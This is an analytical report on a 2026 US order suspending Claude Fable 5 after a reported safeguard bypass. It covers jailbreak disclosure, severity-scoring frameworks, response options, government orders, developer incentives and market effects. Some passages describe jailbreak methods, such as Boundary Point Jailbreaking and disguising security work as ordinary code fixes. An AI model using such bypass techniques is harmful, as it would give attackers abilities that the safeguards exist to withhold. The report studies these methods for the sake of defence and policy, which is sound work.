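Most unprepared companies would start looking for another model the next morning, rather than do nothing for 18 days as assumed above. If the company in this example got a substitute working after five days, it would lose $152,000, with $100,000 of that in the first five days and $52,000 in the other 13. Preparing in advance would then save $80,000 per suspension, worth only $8,000 a year. Preparation is therefore most valuable for companies that cannot switch models quickly, such as those that must validate a new model before using it.

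A substitute is also worth less if the same order might remove it. If there were a one in four chance of that, and the company had no other substitute, the original $28,800 would fall to $21,600. A model from another American developer protects against a dispute between the government and one developer, but less well against a rule for all models above some level of ability. A downloaded model running on the company's own servers is safer in that case, though it may be less capable.

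Accounting for other omissions would raise the value of a substitute. A substitute helps during ordinary outages, which are much more common than government orders. A small company that could not survive a loss of $360,000 should also be willing to pay more than the average loss, as people do when they insure a house. The 10% is the least reliable number because the June order is the only case of its kind, and one case is weak evidence of how often to expect another.

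### What customers and governments abroad concluded

European politicians with very different views saw the suspension as evidence that their countries rely too much on foreign technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called it a wake-up call and warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be disconnected overnight, according to mitk.am. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted Fable 5 back and urged the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, admitted that her country had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves", Dagens reported.

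The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* shows that researchers disagreed about what that would require. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete with Fable 5, and preferred that it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

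Both proposals have a serious weakness. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Building competitive models would therefore take years. Röttger's contracts could be signed sooner, but a contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the June order, so the US government would have to make the promise of continued access. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement for access to advanced US models, according to a Reuters report cited in VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

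Businesses were less eager to leave American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the models were still off, found that most European companies cared more about performance and cost than about where a model came from. The software company SAP had argued that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Siemens said it used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside several American and European ones, and Renault worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek.

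Spreading work across suppliers in this way makes a sudden withdrawal less damaging only if each task can move from one model to another. A company that uses Mistral for translation and Claude for programming still has no substitute for either. Siemens and Renault were describing models they already used, so their examples don't show that the suspension changed what companies buy. New contracts or a shift in spending after June would be evidence of a change, but the reactions from that month are too early to show either.

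## Responding to a safeguard bypass without a full shutdown

A developer can often deal with a safeguard bypass while customers keep using the model. It can train a classifier to catch the technique, send more requests to a weaker model, or suspend the accounts involved. The right choice depends on how much harm the bypass makes possible, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge that. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a framework that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners.

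### From the first report to the decision

Someone who finds a bypass first needs a safe place to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

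Researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's new channel without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may warn other developers about the technique and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they receive no payment. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons, with much stricter secrecy rules. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose even repaired flaws without the company's consent.

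The developer then has to confirm the report. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers should repeat the attack and record how often it works. An expert also needs to check whether the answers are correct. If a model lists 50 software flaws and only two are real, the attacker still has to do most of the skilled work.

Next, testers compare the result with what attackers could get from other models. They should test those models as ordinary customers use them, without a jailbreak. Otherwise, two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's jailbroken model as proof that their own failure did no harm. The comparison must also include some targets that the other models cannot break.

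After scoring the severity and choosing a response, the developer has to tell several groups different things. Other developers need the technique if it might work on their models, and officials may need it too. Customers need to know which tasks will stop working. The public can wait for the details until there is a fix. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally keeps it secret for a few months while it is repaired, and may then publish it.

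### How the severity framework works

Anthropic's framework has four criteria. The first two describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the last two describe how soon it could become a real problem.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
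| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | Anyone can find it online |

In a fuller draft published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the problem soon.

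The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that adds very little ability (1) but is broad, easy and public (4 each) would total 13. One that gives experts a devastating new ability (4) but is narrow, difficult and little known (1 each) would total only 7. Assessors could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first's.

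The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. In this framework, the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change the result, which should prevent the first of those odd rankings. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as a version with no safeguards. If the score is zero, the developer still has to deal with the report, but its ordinary security procedures are enough.

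The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then, so it is too early to treat the framework as an industry standard. A shared score would not by itself commit a government to any particular response.

Other scales give weight to different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, uses the formula

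score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F),

where V is the share of tested developers affected, M the share of tested models affected, R how well the technique works across subjects, and F the quality of the harmful output. Suppose a jailbreak affects only Fable 5, out of ten models from five developers. Even with perfect marks for R and F, it would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.6) = 6.65. This scale is useful for finding weaknesses common to the whole industry, but it understates the danger when one model is far ahead of the rest.

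### Two cases scored as an illustration

The table applies Anthropic's criteria to the June bypass and to an invented emergency in which someone posts a prompt online that unlocks all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, and criminals use it to break into banks. The scores are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published official scores for the June report.

| Criterion | June report, on Anthropic's account | June report, as officials might see it | Invented universal jailbreak |
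|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws | Above zero, if the technique also works on harder targets | Highest |
| Breadth | Not scored | Fairly high: the same request might work on any code | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Medium: a simple request, then several manual steps | Highest |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: several companies reported bypasses | Highest |
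| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The result for the June report depends almost entirely on the first row. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, it does not matter how simple or widely known it was. But if officials had reason to think it worked on harder targets, its simplicity would be alarming. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was "fix this code", which anyone might type. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor but acknowledged that it knew few of the specifics.

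The two sides may also have counted different things. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, refers to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. On 12 June, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If several teams had independently found working techniques, the discoverability score would be higher, but this would not help measure the capability gain.

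Mishcon de Reya and David Sacks both saw a contradiction in calling a model uniquely dangerous while calling a jailbreak of it harmless. Under the framework, Anthropic can hold both positions only if it shows, for each jailbreak, that the capability gain is zero.

The invented case has the same rating as one of Anthropic's examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company rated a public prompt CJS-4 because it disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Active use by criminals is not one of the four criteria, so the prompt would get the same score whether or not attacks had begun. Active use should still change the response, because waiting for a careful repair would then allow more break-ins.

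### Who should do the scoring

A developer that rates the severity of its own failures has a reason to rate them low, because a serious jailbreak embarrasses the company and might lead the government to act against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of a known danger could help people who later sue for negligence. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He says these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own deadlines for repairs.

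Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated level gives only partial protection, because the company can still end the scoring by deciding that the capability gain is zero. Anthropic also uses an internal rubric and its own discretion to set rewards in its bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks.

Others have an interest in the score too. A researcher may earn more from a high score, and a rival company might benefit if a competitor's model goes offline. Officials who have already ordered a withdrawal would find a low score awkward.

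Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include the decision in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, score them, warn every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. FAR.AI might gain work from such a system, but the proposal follows a model used in computer security since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of software flaws.

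CNAS would have CAISI (the government's testing center) and the National Security Agency reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry and judge its severity before officials chose a response. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the same government would hold both the evidence and the power to act on it. An independent tester would be especially useful when the developer and the government are already in dispute, as they were in June.

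### Responses from a new classifier to full withdrawal

Neither of Anthropic's documents specifies a response for each CJS level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against power grids, Anthropic promises to start temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The table orders the main options by how much they take away from affected users.

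| Response | What affected users lose | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Some harmless requests that resemble the attack | Examples of the attack, and harmless requests for measuring false positives |
| Blocking one subject | All help with that subject | A reliable way to recognise the subject, and separate controls for it |
| Fallback for more requests | The stronger model's help with a wider range of work | A tested weaker model with enough capacity |
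| Suspending accounts or a tier | All access for those users | Stored traffic, reliable identity records and an appeals process |
| Withdrawing the model | Everything the model did | A shutdown plan agreed with cloud partners, an older model and prepared notices |

A developer that knows who is using a jailbreak should suspend those accounts first. Suspending ten criminals' accounts doesn't affect other customers, while an imprecise classifier can annoy millions of people.

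Account monitoring can also stop some jailbreaks before they work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker takes harmful prompts that the model refuses and randomly distorts the text until some versions get through. Using the share that gets through as a score, the attacker improves the wording while gradually removing the distortion, until undistorted harmful prompts also work. Such an attack probably triggers many blocks, so a developer could notice the account. A careful attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts, which is one reason to verify identities for the more powerful tiers.

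Training a new classifier is the most precise fix, but it takes time. Anthropic had one ready 18 days after the June order. Changing the safety margin of an existing classifier is faster, but in June this might have blocked a lot of programming, because Amazon's researchers had disguised security work as ordinary coding.

Anthropic could have used a broader fallback instead of leaving the bypass open or switching everything off. It could have sent every request to review or repair code to Claude Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have lost Fable 5's extra ability for that work, but other customers could have kept using the model. An attacker using the reported technique would have received help only from a model that was already on sale. The fallback would still have needed to recognise such requests in any form, and officials might not have trusted an untested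 measure.

Full withdrawal is right when a jailbreak gives attackers serious new abilities and the developer cannot block it quickly enough by other means. The hypothetical bank attacks would justify withdrawal if the prompt worked in every subject area and new accounts appeared as fast as the company closed them. Withdrawal makes much less sense if attackers can get the same help from another model, or if thieves already have the weights and can run the model themselves.

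Universal jailbreaks have not always led to withdrawal. CNAS reports that the UK institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was on sale in June, and OpenAI still offered Sol in August, after its jailbreak had been reported. By comparison, the June order was a severe response to a bypass that Anthropic described as narrow, though officials may have considered Fable 5's underlying model more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

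### What a government order should contain

Sometimes the government will have to act because a developer refuses to, or has missed an attack that the government knows about. An order would do less unnecessary damage if it followed a few rules.

The government should show the developer its evidence, including the prompt and the model's answer, because the developer must reproduce a flaw before it can repair it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June. Officials may need to hide how they learned of an attack, but they can usually share the technique without revealing the source.

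An order also needs an end date. The June letter applied until further notice, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could plan. If an emergency order expired after, say, seven days, the government would have to renew it with written findings or let the model return.

Users should get as much notice as is safe. If nobody is exploiting the bypass, a day's warning would let them save their work and move urgent tasks. During an active attack, the same warning would give criminals another day to use the bypass.

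The scope of an order should match the danger. The June order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check, although the reported bypass involved requests about code. An order to stop Fable 5 from reviewing code would have been easier to follow and would have left most other work unaffected. It would also have covered American criminals, whom the nationality rule as written did not restrict.

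Finally, a court or an independent agency should be able to review the order quickly. Mishcon de Reya notes that a federal judge had already refused to let the Pentagon enforce an earlier measure against Anthropic, finding that the government seemed to be punishing the company. The ruling shows why a company in a dispute with the government would want an outside check, though it does not show that the June order had the same motive.

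### How vehicle recalls and aircraft groundings compare

US law already has procedures for dangerous vehicles and aircraft. A carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, and normally has to notify owners within 60 days. To force a recall, the agency first gives the company its evidence and a chance to reply. If the company still refuses, the government must prove the defect in court. This can take months or years, and owners usually keep driving in the meantime.

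The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act much faster. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. A day earlier, it had said there was no basis for a grounding, but it changed its position after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two flights. The grounding lasted 20 months. The agency can legally issue an emergency order without prior notice, but it must immediately begin a formal proceeding, and those affected can challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

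| | Forced vehicle recall | Emergency aircraft grounding | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | A safety defect, with proof in court if the company refuses | An emergency that requires immediate action | An unacceptable risk of diversion, which the letter asserted without supporting facts |
| Speed | Months or years | Hours or days | Less than a day after Amazon's call |
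| Company's chance to reply | Before the order | Mostly afterwards | Calls that day, then talks afterwards |

The aircraft procedure is the closer match for an AI emergency, but an AI suspension should usually be shorter because a developer can repair a model for every user at once, while airlines must repair each aircraft. Publishing the details is also riskier for AI, because attackers can copy a working jailbreak, while publishing the details of a faulty aircraft part doesn't make the part fail more often.

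### Speed, secrecy and a statutory process

Officials have a strong case for acting quickly when the possible harm is much greater than the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a suspension costs users $20 million a day, while a real emergency would cause $1 billion of damage a day. If suspension would prevent all of that damage and no narrower measure would work, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 2%, so officials could reasonably act before they had good evidence. But if three days of testing cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage would fall to $5 million a day, and they should restore the model. This supports issuing the order quickly and giving it a short time limit.

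The danger of disclosing a bypass technique justifies keeping it from the public until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. That danger is a much weaker reason to withhold the technique from the developer, or from a judge who can review it in private.

In June, Anthropic asked for a process set by statute and warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Every developer expects some jailbreaks, so the warning is persuasive against recalling a model merely because a bypass exists. It is less persuasive against a rule limited to unusually dangerous models and bypasses that unlock their special abilities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making withdrawals harder.

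In their open letter of 14 June, the security leaders pointed out that when the government withdraws a tool to keep it from attackers, defenders lose it too. A statutory process could require officials to estimate the harm from a suspension as well as from the bypass, and to ask affected defenders for evidence when there is time.

US medicines law shows how Congress could combine speed with a fair hearing. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard to the public, but must promptly notify the manufacturer and offer an expedited hearing. A similar law for AI could let officials suspend a model the same day and require them to defend the decision within a week.

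## How the threat of withdrawal changes developers' incentives

A power to withdraw AI models can change what developers do even if the government rarely uses it. A developer that expects officials to withdraw badly protected models has a financial reason to protect its own. That reason disappears if officials are almost as likely to withdraw well-protected models. Since June 2026, developers have consulted officials more and added identity checks, though the suspension of Claude Fable 5 is only one possible cause. Critics predict that developers will become less candid and that customers will move to foreign models, but so far there is little evidence of either effect.

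### When extra safeguards pay

Let C be the cost of extra safeguards, including sales lost when they block harmless requests. Let p₁ be the chance of a suspension without them, p₂ the chance with them, and L the loss a suspension would cause. The safeguards pay for themselves if

C < (p₁ − p₂)L.

The table uses invented figures, with C at $50 million and L at $500 million.

| | Orders depend on safeguards | Orders hardly depend on safeguards |
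|---|---|---|
| Chance of suspension without extra safeguards | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chance with them | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Expected loss avoided | $250 million | $10 million |
| Worth $50 million? | Yes | No |

A developer facing a 90% chance of suspension is at much greater risk than one facing 60%, but has less reason to improve its safeguards. The threat encourages developers to improve their safeguards only if doing so makes a suspension order much less likely.

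Developers also need to know which safeguards would satisfy officials. Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted its controls without ever explaining them. Anthropic learned that blocking the technique in Amazon's report helped to end the suspension, but other developers cannot tell from this how strong their own classifiers must be. Even if officials reward good safeguards, a developer that does not know the standard may assume that extra spending would achieve nothing.

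Officials might also base their decisions on other factors, such as how quickly a company cooperates. Semafor reported that Anthropic had brushed off the White House's concerns about Fable 5's safeguards before the order. If that was the real reason for the order, the easiest way for a developer to avoid withdrawal is to do what officials ask quickly. Quick compliance could prevent harm in an emergency, but it doesn't make a classifier any better at recognising an attack.

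### Keeping the model restricted instead

A developer can also avoid much of the risk by offering the model only to approved customers. Suppose a general release would earn $400 million before the cost of extra safeguards or a suspension, while a restricted release would earn $150 million with no risk of suspension. With C and L as before, the expected results in millions of dollars are:

| Choice | Safeguards cut the chance from 0.60 to 0.10 | From 0.90 to 0.88 | From 0.10 to 0.08 |
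|---|---|---|---|
| General release as it is | 100 | −50 | 350 |
| General release with extra safeguards | 300 | −90 | 310 |
| Restricted release | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The developer adds safeguards only when they sharply reduce the chance of suspension. It keeps the model restricted if suspension is likely even with them, and releases the model without them if suspension is unlikely anyway.

A severe but arbitrary threat of withdrawal can therefore keep well-protected models from the public as well as dangerous ones. Part of the developer's $250 million loss would reflect work that ordinary customers could have done with the model.

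Restricted release also carries some risk, since the June order covered Claude Mythos 5 too. If a restricted model had a 30% chance of a suspension costing $100 million, its expected value would fall from $150 million to $120 million. Restriction would still be the best choice for a developer facing a 90% chance of losing a general release.

### What developers have done since June

The table compares the main predictions with what developers and customers have done.

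| Predicted effect | Conduct since June 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier consultation with government | Anthropic promised testing before release; OpenAI worked with officials on GPT-5.6 Sol | Observed |
| Heavier blocking of harmless requests | Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier; later versions blocked less | Observed, then eased |
| Identity checks | Anthropic and OpenAI tightened checks for their security programmes | Observed for restricted access |
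| More restricted releases | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon went to selected users first | Observed, alongside general releases |
| Less candour about dangerous abilities | OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra Critical | Argued |
| Less willingness to share bypass reports | Anthropic opened a reporting channel | Argued |
| Customers moving to open-weight or foreign models | European politicians called for more independence | Argued |

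The change in consultation is the easiest to connect with the suspension. Fortune (2026) read Anthropic's 30 June announcement as an attempt to settle national security concerns early and avoid another delay. But Anthropic had worked with government testers before the suspension order, and President Trump had already ordered a voluntary review framework on 2 June. The suspension probably led Anthropic to commit more firmly to something it was already doing.

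The restricted releases have plausible causes other than the threat of withdrawal. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview two months before the order, and models have become better at hacking since then. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Developers also kept putting powerful models on general release, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The new identity checks apply to customers who want reduced safeguards, so they would not have solved the problem Anthropic faced in June, when the order required it to know the nationality of everyone using Fable 5. Developers might have added such checks even without the threat of withdrawal, because a model that helps with attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands.

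Commercial pressure has also led developers to loosen some safeguards. In September, for example, Anthropic softened its 30-day data-retention rule. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI had announced an option without retention less than a month earlier. Under the new rule, Anthropic receives an alert if automated checks find a problem, but cannot read the related data. The change suggests that fear of another suspension did not outweigh all of Anthropic's other concerns.

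### Candour and bypass reports

A developer that tells the government about a weakness in its model may give officials a reason to suspend it. Suppose officials suspend a model after 20% of voluntary reports. If the developer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else reveals the weakness, and officials then suspend the model 80% of the time, so the overall chance of suspension is 8%. If a suspension costs the developer $500 million, the expected cost is $100 million with a report and $40 million without one.

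Officials could reverse that incentive by treating voluntary reports more leniently. If they suspended models after only 5% of such reports, reporting would cost a developer $25 million on average, while staying silent would still cost $40 million. They could also punish concealment more heavily. Either approach needs a record of similar cases that developers can trust, but there has been only one suspension so far.

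The threat of withdrawal may also discourage companies that test other developers' models from reporting problems to officials. According to the Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) reproduces, Amazon's report led to the June order. The shutdown hurt a company in which Amazon had invested. Another company in that position might now tell only the developer, or wait for a fix before telling officials. This fear is reasonable, but outsiders cannot count the reports that companies decide not to make.

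Anthropic has publicly moved towards more reporting by promising to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and opening a channel for researchers. Neither step shows how often it shares reports in practice.

The evidence mostly goes against the prediction that the threat of withdrawal would make developers less candid about dangerous abilities. After the government forced a competitor's models off the market, OpenAI still announced in August that Astra might have reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. Anthropic continued to publish detailed test results. Either company could still be withholding other findings.

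Anthropic seems to believe that its public position on safety could harm it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning to investors that this position could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This belief would give the company a motive to say less about safety, but the warning doesn't show that it has done so.

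### Open-weight and foreign rivals

The argument about rivals is that if customers who need a dependable service expect more withdrawal orders, some will choose a downloadable or foreign model, even a less capable one. American developers would then lose revenue to competitors, and more work would move to models whose safeguards nobody can repair centrally. A policy meant to make AI safer could therefore reduce the share of AI use that anyone can supervise.

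The threat also affects some developers more than others. An order can shut down a developer's entire product if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but can stop little of the model's use once the developer has published the weights. If officials use the power often, publishing weights becomes more attractive.

How far customers move away from American models depends on how much better those models are than the alternatives. The hypothetical company in the earlier example of customer losses could expect to lose $36,000 a year to suspensions without a substitute and $7,200 with one. If Claude is worth $50,000 a year more to that company than a downloadable model, the company should keep Claude and prepare a substitute. A hospital that needs months to validate a new model would have a stronger reason to choose one that nobody can switch off. So the first customers to leave would probably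 be those that find it hardest to change models in an emergency.

A European company that switches from an American model to one hosted in China would depend on the Chinese government's decisions instead of the American government's. Downloading the weights avoids this, but the company then has to pay for the hardware and keep the system secure.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places improve and grow faster. The warning concerns regulation in general and is not evidence that the June order caused customers to leave. Anthropic also benefits if policymakers believe it.

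Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the Pentagon, a large customer, had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The reason was the dispute over military use, which began months before the suspension.

Anthropic's customer figures don't show customers leaving in large numbers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. As a group, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, even counting those who had left or cut their spending. But foreign sales could have grown more slowly than these totals, and many customers can spend more on Claude while also trying open-weight models.

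### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic's leaders can therefore accept a financial loss for the sake of safety more easily than the simple calculation implies, though they still need money to compete.

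Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the prospectus's discussion of the suspension on 2 October, before the filing itself was public. In the version Reuters had seen, Anthropic recounted the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and warned that the government could take similar action again. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the final outcome.

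A longer copy of the Reuters report, Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, adds that government contracts supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The direct loss of federal business was therefore small, but an order that stops sales to everyone threatens far more revenue. Reuters also compared the warning with one from SpaceX, which had told investors it could lose business if its relations with government agencies worsened. Anthropic's warning was broader because it covered customers with no government connection.

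The prospectus separately warns that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand more protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A customer worried about Anthropic's relations with the government would have had both this dispute and the suspension to consider.

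Anthropic also warned investors that it might discover a model's new abilities only after release and then need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A developer therefore has some reason to build good safeguards even if no government threatens to order a withdrawal.

These warnings show which risks Anthropic thought investors should know about, but not how likely it considered them. Companies tend to describe risks broadly, partly because investors may sue over an omission. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) dates the first confidential draft to 1 June, eleven days before the order, so Anthropic must have added the passage about the suspension later. The company kept that passage after the controls ended.

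Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Nolan calls the risk warnings perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public, and notes that they fill about 94 pages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Neither judgement can show whether the June order made Anthropic write more cautiously.

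### What investors did

Investors reacted mildly to the first news of the suspension. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* describes a contract that tracked Anthropic's expected value before its shares were on sale. The contract traded near record highs above $1,800 after Fable 5's launch, then fell 3.7% on news of the order. The outstanding contracts were worth only about $8.6 million, so a few traders could have moved the price. The drop therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic lost $37 billion, which would be 3.7% of a $1 trillion valuation.

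FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate. The forecaster updated a financial model of Anthropic six days after the order, then repeated two of the forecasts after the government lifted the controls. In the table, the forecaster gave Anthropic a 90% chance of exceeding the "low" value and a 90% chance of listing by the "late" date.

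| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension | After the controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median IPO date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late IPO date | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not given |
| Median value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low value 90 days after listing | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
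| Median annual revenue rate, May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not updated |

The forecaster thought the order had made bad outcomes more likely but had hardly changed the most likely one. Anthropic would have had to describe an active order against its best model, and questions from the securities regulator could have delayed the listing. Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on other models, so the order left it largely unaffected.

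The forecaster did not attribute the rise in the median valuation to the order. In the few days between the two estimates, SpaceX had listed at a high price, which raised expectations for other large AI companies. The figures are one forecaster's estimates, and FutureSearch sells forecasting tools.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. A suspension that had ended four and a half months earlier did not prevent a successful listing.

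Investors had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value during the autumn, but the reported reasons concern later events. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and fell again after a 6.4% drop in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. Investors may still have priced in some risk of another suspension, but that cannot be separated from their other concerns.

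### Revenue after the suspension

Anthropic's revenue continued to rise. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. By 31 October, annualized revenue was $81 billion, up $10 billion from a month earlier.

The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, and Anthropic lost its sales of Fable 5 in June. Third-quarter revenue is therefore a poor measure of the direct loss, though it could show whether customers stayed away afterwards.

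Anthropic's reported growth implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, and no customer had used another Claude model instead, 18 days without it would have cost Anthropic roughly $228 million. The actual loss of sales was probably smaller, since many customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8. A long delay to the IPO might have cost Anthropic much more.

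Thezvi considered Anthropic's third-quarter growth disappointing and offered several explanations: customers disliked some of its Opus models and the data-retention rule, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may be seasonal. He did not mention the suspension. With so many other possible causes, it would be hard to attribute even a visible slowdown to the order.

To isolate the order's effect on Anthropic, an analyst would need to know how the company would have done without it. No other developer provides a clean comparison. OpenAI was not suspended, but it faced pressure from the same officials and launched different models. The Pentagon dispute, changes in the stock market and Anthropic's new products also affected the company during the same months. Strong growth therefore does not show that the suspension was harmless, because revenue might have grown faster without it.

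### A correction to the race, or a penalty for candour

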